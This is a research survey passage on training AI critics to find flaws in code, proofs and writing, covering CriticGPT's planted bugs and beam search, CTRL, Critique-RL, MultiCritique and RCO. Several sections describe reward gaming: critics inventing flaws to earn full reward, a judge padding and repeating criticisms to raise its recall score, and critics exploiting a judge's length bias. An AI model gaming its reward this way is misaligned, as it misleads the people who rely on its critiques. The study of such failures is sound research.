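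The gap between discriminating and critiquing also appears in much stronger models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on checking 888 mathematical proofs that experts had annotated. On the invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 73.3% when only the verdict counted and 55.1% when it also had to locate the errors and give sound reasons. The average drop across the models was 12.3 points. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated harmless omissions or notation as serious errors.

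A benchmark that grades only verdicts misses this problem, and *RealCritic* (2025) gives examples of poor critiques that an earlier benchmark had counted as good because their verdicts were right. The same weakness affects training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model rewarded only for giving a proof the right score can invent flaws and still earn full reward. They added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real and whether they justified the score. The second model's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate, so at least part of the gap came from how the critic was trained.

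## Critics trained on a reward model's scores

A critic that learns only by imitation is unlikely to report flaws that its human teachers would have missed. Reinforcement learning loosens this limit because people only need to recognise a good critique, not write one. OpenAI applied this idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. It was trained largely as ChatGPT was, with critiques in place of answers. The main difference is that people start by deliberately putting bugs into the code.

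### Planting bugs

McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from the data OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. They kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and used the largest block of code in each. For most of the training data, contractors edited the code to add subtle bugs, a step the team call tampering. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

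Contractors tested each bug on a language-model critic and looked for bugs it missed in at least one of three attempts. This rule mostly filters out easy bugs. A bug the critic catches half the time passes the test 88% of the time, while one it catches 90% of the time passes only 27%. The team didn't enforce the rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both researchers and critics. The team also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors designed many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

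The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", was the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed severe problems, whether it nitpicked or invented problems, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others.

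The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating, so its single score combines bugs found, bugs invented and style, weighted however the contractors chose to weight them. Contractors also tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, and the reward model may have learned some of that bias. But they occasionally rated a model's critique above their own.

### Why a known bug makes ratings more consistent

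Suppose a function correctly protects "/safedir" by calling os.path.realpath(), which resolves symlinks, and a contractor replaces that call with os.path.abspath(), which doesn't. One critique is that a symlink can now lead outside the directory. Another, in more polished prose, is that an error message is vague and a comment is missing.

A rater who knows about the change can easily choose between the two critiques. Anyone else has to check whether the warning is true, decide how much it matters, and look for problems that both critiques missed. Some raters will settle for the better-written critique. McAleese's team cite these difficulties as reasons not to rely on unmodified code. They add that many ordinary answers contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little.

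Knowing about a planted bug helps a rater judge only part of a critique. If the critique also reports another problem, the rater has to check that claim without help. The team's raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, and less on the critique's other qualities.

Experts also disagree about critiques of code. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked three expert developers to label whether each of 60 comments by an AI code reviewer identified a known defect, made some other valid suggestion, or was noise. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

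McAleese and colleagues tested the value of planted bugs by training critics only on comparisons from unmodified code. These critics did far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The team suspect that disagreement among raters produced a worse reward model, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because removing the altered code also removed most of the severe bugs and probably much of the training data. The team used GPT-4 to evaluate these critics because the results were too poor to justify paying for human ratings.

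### Training on the score

CriticGPT's reward model started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT's. The team trained it on all their comparisons of critiques, plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as their available compute allowed. They then used PPO to train the critic on requests for critiques from the same dataset.

To isolate the effect of the new data, the team also trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar budget on ordinary ChatGPT data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT found more real problems than this version and made fewer false claims. It also made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training, but its critiques could be less comprehensive.

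This is partly because training made the critic more cautious. The critic also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The bugs that contractors invented may have been subtle, but they differed from the mistakes language models make. A reward model trained mainly on invented bugs rewards the critic less for reporting those mistakes.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

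The team's remedy was to search for longer critiques after training. CriticGPT writes in a fixed format, in which it quotes a piece of the code, called a highlight, and then comments on it. Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) uses this format to make the critic continue looking for problems:

1. Add the marker that opens a highlight, so that the critic has to quote some code and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
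2. Score the resulting critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each, along with any closing paragraph that has no highlight. Then add the opening marker again and sample four continuations of each.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds produces 4 continuations of 2 critiques, or 8. The total is

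$$4 \times [2 \times 3 + 1] = 28$$

The search then chooses among all 28, including the short critiques from the first round. It picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \text{length bonus} \times \text{number of highlights}$$

Suppose one critique scores 1.2 with two highlights and another scores 0.9 with four.

| | Two highlights | Four highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 1.2 | 0.9 |
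| Total with a bonus of 0.1 | **1.4** | 1.3 |
| Total with a bonus of 0.2 | 1.6 | **1.7** |

The shorter critique wins with a bonus of 0.1 and loses with 0.2. The choice changes at 0.15, because the two extra highlights reduce the reward model's score by 0.3, or 0.15 each. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, for which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, their results are for the version that averaged four highlights.

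### Finding bugs and inventing them

A longer critique is more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. Suppose a critic's four best comments have chances of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20% of being right. On average, the first two contain 1.3 real problems and 0.7 false ones, while all four contain 1.8 real problems and 2.2 false ones. The last two comments therefore add three false problems for every real one.

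CriticGPT's full critique of the earlier "/safedir" function has this problem. After the correct warning about startswith(), it includes an objection that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing, and a warning that printing an error message could expose the program's internal workings. McAleese's team acknowledge that the critic overstates how serious these issues are.

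Developers can use the length bonus to choose how much of this to accept without retraining the critic. But the bonus increases with every highlight, whether or not the comment on it is true, so only the reward model's score discourages invented bugs. Choosing the best of 28 critiques can also favor those that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

CriticGPT still needed reinforcement learning in addition to the search. Using the same search and reward model with ChatGPT made its critiques more comprehensive, but they still contained many false claims. CriticGPT could reach combinations of comprehensiveness and accuracy that ChatGPT couldn't.

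Nobody knew which setting would be best for collecting preference labels. Finding out was too expensive, because the team would have had to collect separate labels with each setting and train a model on each set.

### CriticGPT against human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on code with planted bugs, which they had kept out of training, and on ChatGPT answers with natural bugs that an earlier rater had noticed and described clearly. Contractors saw the original description of the bug and compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They never rated their own critiques.

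The contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

| Comparison | Bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Model critiques and human critiques | Planted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT and human critiques | Natural | 62.8% |
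| Human critiques written with CriticGPT's help and without it | Natural | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. On natural bugs, its interval for how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to human ones is 60.5% to 65.1%. A 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%, so the preference for CriticGPT is clear but its size is less certain.

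CriticGPT had an advantage on planted bugs because it had trained on many bugs of that kind. The set of natural bugs favored people, since it included only bugs that a person had already caught. The true difference between CriticGPT and people on all of ChatGPT's bugs could therefore be larger or smaller than either result suggests.

ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese's team think this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the relevant Python libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. The team believe better human reviewers could outperform these models, so the results apply to the people labelling OpenAI's data rather than to the best programmers.

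The researchers compared models of different sizes with and without the training to estimate how much it helped. They calculated, using what they call a naive extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's performance on planted bugs when CriticGPT was used without search. CriticGPT had trained to find this kind of bug, so its advantage on natural bugs was probably smaller.

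### People working with the critic

For the human-machine teams, the researchers pre-filled each contractor's review with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Teams of people working with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people did alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their main advantage over CriticGPT was making fewer false claims and nitpicks, though people working alone made the fewest. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false claims than the model-only search did at any setting.

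This fits what the contractors did. If they mostly accepted or deleted the critic's comments, they could remove false claims but would add few of the bugs the critic missed. They didn't catch every false claim either. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the critic, acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic had invented.

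### "Flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues next tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code, unlike the critic's training examples. The version without search wrote one critique of each answer. If it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate test where a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

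The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the critique didn't necessarily make a reviewer four times as likely to notice a problem. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total. People would then find as many bad answers as they would by rereading everything, but with a quarter of the reviews. Some reviewers may also have believed false critiques.

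The result still suggests the critic was useful for choosing which answers people should recheck. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, reviewers found more problems and saw fewer invented ones.

### Competition code

In most of these experiments, people decided whether a critique was good. The team also ran an experiment in which programs could determine the right answer. The researchers sampled many solutions to difficult programming-competition problems and paired one that passed all its tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. Some also saw one critique of each solution.

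The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers suspect that they gave the critic too little computation. ChatGPT had many attempts at each problem, but the critic, an early GPT-4-sized version without search, had only one at each solution. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the final CriticGPT would have helped, but it shows that people can rate a critic's critiques highly even when the critiques don't make their decisions more accurate on harder problems.

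### The discriminator experiment

To check that the planted bugs left no obvious traces, the team also trained discriminators, classifiers that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled with the task, but larger ones did steadily better.

The second aim was to measure the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it, which Saunders and colleagues had studied. If training a discriminator draws out all of a model's knowledge about bugs, critics should rarely find bugs that the discriminator misses. But the discriminator's scores predicted the critics' success poorly, and critics caught many bugs that the discriminator confidently missed, as described in the previous section. McAleese's team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't draw out all of a model's knowledge, and they did not pursue the gap further.

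### From CriticGPT to code review

All of these results come from GPT-4-era models reviewing short programs. Most bugs were each confined to one place in the code, and the critics couldn't search a larger codebase. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT influenced the reviewer's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, whereas a length bonus can only improve one of these by worsening the other.

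The developers put accuracy before finding every bug, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each C is a cost. Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct warning would save 60 minutes, the comment is worthwhile when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If it would save only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. The right balance therefore depends on how severe the bug is, which a fixed bonus for each highlight ignores.

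Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for models that provide rewards during training, because missing a mistake there can be worse than raising a false alarm, and the checker can have extra information about the task. They therefore warn against using one model for both purposes.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That rate depends on the comments' usefulness as well as their accuracy, since a programmer can reasonably ignore a correct but trivial comment. It also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

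Pereira and colleagues separately measured how useful AI code reviewers' comments were and how many defects they found, using 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. Judges considered 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. Newer models may do better, but the results show a weakness in any reward based only on the comments a critic makes, because raters without a known bug to check for can easily reward a useful critique that misses the most important problem.

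False claims also remain common. In *CodeReviewBench* (2026), people checked 150 comments by 11 automated code reviewers and found that only 60.7% identified a real issue.

### Learned critique scores in mathematics

The closest later equivalent of CriticGPT's reward model is in mathematics. Shao and colleagues, whose second model checks whether a critic's reported flaws are real, trained that model on expert ratings. Experts gave critiques of proofs a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the second model learned to predict these scores. The critic's reward is then

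$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{critique}}$$

where s is the expert's score for the proof, s′ is the critic's score for it, and R_critique is the second model's score for the critique. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0. If a critic gives it 0 for an invented reason and the second model notices, the critic's reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A critic that finds the real gap but considers it minor, and so gives the proof 0.5, can still get a reward of 0.5. Because the terms are multiplied rather than added, a correct score can't compensate for a false critique.

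The critic was trained to maximise the critique scores described in the previous section, so their rise shows only an increase in proxy reward. Only new expert ratings could confirm that the critiques improved as much. The team did find that expert judgements agreed well with labels from a related automatic process, which generated many critiques of each proof and kept the reported flaws that most of the second model's checks confirmed. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

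Kong and colleagues also reward a critic for its analysis of a proof, but their scoring model can compare the analysis with an expert's, which serves much the same purpose as the description of a planted bug. They run the trained critic eight times and accept a proof only if it passes every time. If each run has an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, eight runs have a 94% chance of catching it. But if each run wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs, eight runs reject 34%. Running a critic more times therefore involves the same tradeoff as writing longer critiques. Their full system still did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs.

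### Learning from human critiques again

Planting bugs is harder in essays or advice, where people may disagree about what counts as a flaw. Two 2026 projects instead train judges that critique two answers before choosing between them, and score the critiques by how well they match human-written ones.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a correct choice came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then gave judges extra reward when their choice was correct and their main criticisms matched a person's. For examples without a human critique, a separate reward model predicted this extra reward. That model became less accurate as the judge changed, unless the team kept updating it.

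In the team's early experiments, the judge clearly learned to exploit its score. When the team rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the judge's critique included, the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. Its reward rose, but its performance on benchmarks fell. The team switched to F1, which also takes into account the share of the judge's points that match the human's. After long training, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, so the team had to make the scoring model check for repetition.

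The final method improved average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports a larger improvement, to 64.8%, but that average leaves out one of the benchmarks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a model on 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of two answers should make. A second component labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique scores

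$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that gets three of five points right and leaves out the other two scores 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead, it scores 0.6, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. The formula counts only points on the list, so an invented flaw unrelated to them doesn't lower the score unless it leads the judge to the wrong choice.

With a small Qwen model, this method averaged 69.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% when the reward depended only on the choice. Li's team also tested Wang's method on the same data, where it gained 0.3 points with the Qwen model and lost 0.2 with a Gemma model, so its benefit seems to depend on the setup.

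Even with the full method, GPT-5.5 rated the critiques as unreliable for 17% of the Gemma model's correct choices. Removing the critique score from the reward raised that share to 26%, so the score seems to improve the reasons as well as the choices.

### Preferred critiques and useful ones

A critique that people or models prefer may still do little to help correct an answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained five critics with DPO on a language model's preferences between critiques. They measured how often refinements based on the critiques were better than the original answers. This rate rose by 4.5 and 10.2 percentage points for two critics, while the change for the other three ranged from −2.9 to 1.5 points. All five did better when the team rewarded them for the refinements instead.

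## Critics rewarded for the corrections they produce

Developers can score a critique indirectly, by its effect on the answer. They give the critique to the model that wrote the answer, have that model revise it, and reward the critic if the revision is better. In the earlier "/safedir" example, a program could run the revised function on "/safedir_old/keys.txt" and on a symlink, and reward the critic only if the function refuses both. Nobody has to read the critique, so polished prose doesn't raise the reward by itself. But the reward also depends on how well the other model follows advice, and on how reliably anyone can tell that the revision is better.

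### CTRL and code that passes its tests

Programming problems with tests make a better refinement easy to recognise. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used them to train a critic with a method they call CTRL. A frozen model writes a solution y to a problem x, the critic Q writes a critique c, and the frozen model π writes a refinement y′. Training maximises

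$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y')\big], \qquad c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y), \quad y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)$$

where θ stands for the critic's parameters, and R is 1 if the refinement passes every test and 0 otherwise. Each critique contains an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The critic never sees the tests. Its instructions forbid it to give a direct solution, which would be another way to earn the reward.

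Few critiques of solutions to a hard problem lead to a working program, so the team first trained the critic by imitation. They ran each solution and turned the result into a hint for a model writing a critique. If the solution failed some tests, the hint gave an input, the expected output and the actual output. If the solution crashed, the hint gave the error and the code responsible. A solution that failed every test got advice to start again, and one that passed got brief praise. The team then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and solution alone.

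The critic was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, because the value network had been unstable in PPO runs. The critic wrote eight critiques of each solution, and the frozen model wrote one refinement for each critique. If two of the eight refinements pass, the critiques that led to them each get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. All eight critiques start from the same solution, so the problem's difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. Luck can still distort it, because a good refinement sometimes follows a poor critique.

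The critic and the frozen model both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. These are results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all solutions:

| Feedback on the first solution | Passes after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained model's critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
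| Untrained model's critique, using test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o's critique | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critic trained by imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After training by imitation alone, the CTRL critic was better at recognising failed solutions, but its advice broke nearly as many programs as it fixed. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this problem. After one round of critique and revision, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. It was trained only on single rounds, but further rounds kept helping.

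The reward depends only on the tests, not on whether the critique's diagnosis is true. In one problem from the paper, the task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The first solution counted each kind correctly and added the two totals, so it double-counted substrings that met both conditions. The critic mentioned the overlap, but it also wrongly claimed that the code examined only runs of the same digit. It then recommended checking every substring with nested loops, which would give the right answer, but slowly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, more solutions passed overall after CTRL's advice, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

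The critic could also help a stronger model it hadn't trained with. On CodeContests, it raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, it raised GPT-4o's pass rate by only about one point, while the untrained Qwen critic raised it by three.

### A two-state model of revision

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with a simple model in which a solution is either right or wrong. Suppose 10% of solutions are right at the start. In each round, a right solution has a 90% chance of staying right and a wrong one has a 30% chance of becoming right. If p is the share of right solutions, then

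$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.3\,(1 - p_t)$$

The first round gives 0.09 + 0.27, or 36%. The second gives 51.6% and the third 61%. Accuracy stops rising at 75%, where the two flows balance, because 10% of the right solutions then equals 30% of the wrong ones. In general, the limit is

$$p^* = \frac{\text{chance of fixing}}{\text{chance of fixing} + \text{chance of breaking}}$$

A weaker critic that keeps 70% of right solutions and fixes 15% of wrong ones has a limit of 33%. The limit doesn't depend on the model's starting accuracy, so the same critic can help a weak model and harm a strong one. With the first critic, a model that starts at 90% falls to 84% after one round. On CodeContests, five rounds of advice from the untrained Qwen critic similarly lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.6% to 19.5%.

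CTRL's measured rates are far from those in the example. In one round, it kept 89% of right solutions but fixed only 5% of wrong ones. If those rates stayed constant, the pass rate would reach 22% after five rounds and eventually 32%, but the measured pass rate after five rounds was 16.2%. One likely reason is that constant rates would require all wrong solutions to be equally easy to fix, whereas in practice the easy ones get fixed first. CTRL also stops revising a solution once the critic judges it correct, so a mistaken verdict can end revision early.

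### Timid and aggressive critics

A critic therefore needs two abilities: telling right answers from wrong ones, and giving advice that leads to a correction. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding refinements alone doesn't reliably teach the first. They trained a critic based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tried three rewards:

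| Answer before and after revision | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critics trained with the first two rewards preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Similar results are expected from these two rewards, because for any given first answer they differ only by a constant. Critics trained with the third reward corrected more wrong answers but were also more likely to turn right ones wrong.

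A critic that can't judge answers could end up either approving everything or demanding changes every time, depending on the reward. On GSM8K, the answering model got 66% of problems right without a critic, so a critic that approves everything would get an average final-correctness reward of 0.66 if the answers don't change. Suppose that demanding changes every time would keep 70% of right answers and fix 30% of wrong ones. The average would then be 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3, or 0.56, which is lower than for approving everything. Under the weighted reward, demanding changes gets the higher reward, 0.19 compared with 0.13 for approving everything.

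Xi and colleagues saw the same weakness in the critics' verdicts. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at the other kind.

### Rewarding verdicts as well as refinements

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 if not, and no revision takes place. In the second, its reward is

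$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

minus a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The first term is the final correctness of the refinement, and the second continues to reward correct verdicts.

These are results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the critic and the answering model built on the same base model:

| Critic | Final accuracy, 3B (%) | Correct verdicts, 3B (%) | Final accuracy, 7B (%) | Correct verdicts, 7B (%) |
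|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – | 45.7 | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2 | 66.5 | 51.8 | 67.6 |
| CTRL's method | 46.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 48.6 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 85.2 |

The critic's verdicts improved much more than final accuracy did, because the other model may not be able to correct an answer even when the critic recognises that it's wrong. Across three maths datasets, the 7B critic raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points over no critic, but by only 2.4 points on one of them, AQuA.

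The separate first stage seems less important than rewarding verdicts at all. On MATH with the 3B models, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.6% without the first stage. It fell to 47.3% when the second stage had neither the verdict reward nor the penalty that helped preserve the critic's judgement. The method also helped when the team told the critics which answers were wrong, so learning to judge answers seems to have improved their advice too.

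Gains were smaller with a strong answering model. The 7B critic raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH problems. Training a critic can still be a good use of computing power. When the team trained the 7B answering model directly with reinforcement learning, it reached 49.8% on MATH, and only 56.8% when they took the most common of 12 answers.

Other work combines the two rewards in different ways. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards correct verdicts and successful refinements in mathematics. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic to help detect sarcasm, rewards feedback only when it brings a visible improvement, to discourage generic advice.

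Learning can also be slow when a model's reward depends on another model's reaction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a judge of the correct verdict. The paper suggests that the judge's decisions may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

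The answering model can also be trained this way. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model for how its answers change after it receives feedback. On a chemistry test, the score of a model trained with ordinary GRPO fell from 56.0% to 54.5% after feedback, while the score of one trained with ReCrit rose from 50.5% to 61.0%.

### MultiCritique: refinements as a filter

Essays and summaries have no tests, so a learned preference has to decide whether the refinement is better. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, use such a preference to clean the data for a critic's reward model. Their method, MultiCritique, builds its training pairs in three steps:

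1. Four language models criticise the same answer. Each critique is a list of separate points, and each point names one flaw and suggests a repair.
2. GPT-4 sorts the points into seven quality categories. Each category has a severity score from 1 to 5, set by people, for how bad the point is. A critique's total measures its faults, and two critiques form a pair if their totals differ by more than 5.
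3. Four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, giving 32 refinements per critique. A reward model scores them, and the pair survives only if the critique with fewer faults also has the higher average. For maths problems, the team check the final answers instead.

Suppose one critique has a severity total of 2 and another has 9. The first is preferred because its total is lower, but if its refinements score 0.6 on average and the other's score 0.8, the team drops the pair. This check matters because the severity total counts a critique's bad points but not the flaws it missed, so a critique that reports very little can look excellent.

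The 19,700 surviving pairs are used to train a second reward model, which scores critiques, and PPO then trains the critic on those scores. PPO includes no revision step, so the critic's reward is a prediction based on the critique, as it was for CriticGPT. The refinements affect the reward only through the choice of training pairs.

| Critic | Critique quality (1–10) | Refinement quality (1–10) | Maths and code refinements that pass (%) |
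|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.33 |
| PPO without the filter | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.79 |
| PPO with the filter | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.26 |

The filter clearly helped, since PPO without it produced worse critiques than imitation alone. But GPT-4 gave the ratings in the first two columns, and it had also sorted the points in the training data. In the last column, where scores are based on correct answers and tests, PPO did not improve on imitation.

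### RCO: refinements as the reward

Yu and colleagues reward the critic for the refinements its critiques lead to. Their method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), defines a critique's utility as the probability that a judge prefers a refinement based on it to the original answer. The answering model writes five refinements from the critique, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compares each with the original twice, once in each order. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the estimated utility. If the refinements win six of the ten comparisons, tie two and lose two, the utility is 0.7.

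Training then moves the critic towards

$$p^*(c) \propto p(c)\, e^{U(c)/\beta}$$

where p(c) is the critique's original probability, U(c) is its utility and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The team used β = 0.1. If two critiques of an answer have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the first should therefore become e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the second as it was before. DPO on critique pairs records only which critique won, while this method also uses the size of the difference.

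With GPT-4 as the judge at test time, RCO raised average utility by 8 to 15 percentage points for five critics. Results on tasks with known answers suggest that much of this gain was real. The share of revised GSM8K answers that were correct was 58% with advice from the untrained Llama-3-8B critic, 61% after the critic was trained on direct preferences between critiques, and 71% after RCO. The improvement on a set of programming problems was much smaller, from 39.3% to 41.1%.

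Pairs of human evaluators agreed on 74–80% of comparisons between refinements but only 59–63% of comparisons between critiques, so preferences between refinements may be a less noisy training signal. In the team's analysis, training on direct preferences between critiques led to critiques that were more thorough than RCO's but made vaguer suggestions. RCO's critiques gave specific steps that the answering model could follow.

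### What a second attempt achieves without a critic

A critic's raw utility greatly overstates its contribution, because a model can improve its answer just by trying again. In Yu's tests, GPT-4 preferred the refinement 72.6% of the time when models revised their own answers without a critique. Three of the five untrained critics scored below that, while the RCO critics scored between 78.8% and 84.3%.

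*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured this more carefully on writing tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revised the same answers using different kinds of feedback, and a benchmark's standard evaluator scored the results out of 100. The original answers averaged 72.33.

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
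| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| The best critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better refinements | 2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

Nearly half of the 2.11-point gain was available without any critique. TAIScore, the team's own reward, is meant to separate that part from the gain due to the critique. Its judge reads the original answer, the critique and the refinement together, then gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the model followed the advice, and whether that weakness improved.

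The team also found that better-looking critiques are not always more usable. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, a 32-billion-parameter critic recommended reworking the symbolism, rivalry, climax and ending together. A judge rated this critique 9.00 out of 10, but the 8-billion-parameter model revising the story carried out only isolated parts of it, and the revision scored 3.50 for how well it followed the advice. A smaller critic suggested a few local changes. Its critique scored 8.33, and the revision scored 8.75 for following it.

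*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared giving agents a critic's advice with having them try again without it, on online shopping and simulated science tasks. Agents consistently improved more with the advice, and its advantage grew late in training, when the critic had been learning alongside the agent.

### When the preference is biased

Suppose an answer is short and contains a wrong date, and the judge is biased toward long answers. One critique corrects the date, and the judge prefers the refinement in seven of ten comparisons. Another asks for two more paragraphs of background, and the judge prefers the refinement in nine of ten. RCO would then multiply the probability of the request for padding, relative to that of the correction, by 7.4. The critic can therefore exploit the judge without saying anything false, by recommending what the judge overrates.

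A bias that favours every refinement equally does not train the critic to produce one critique over another. The harmful biases are those that some outputs trigger more than others, as with the shortcuts that policies learn.

Judges differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that all except a Skywork model preferred longer responses. As with reward models, accuracy figures can hide such differences. Some biases are small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, and found that a Gemma judge did so by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, relative to the other judges.

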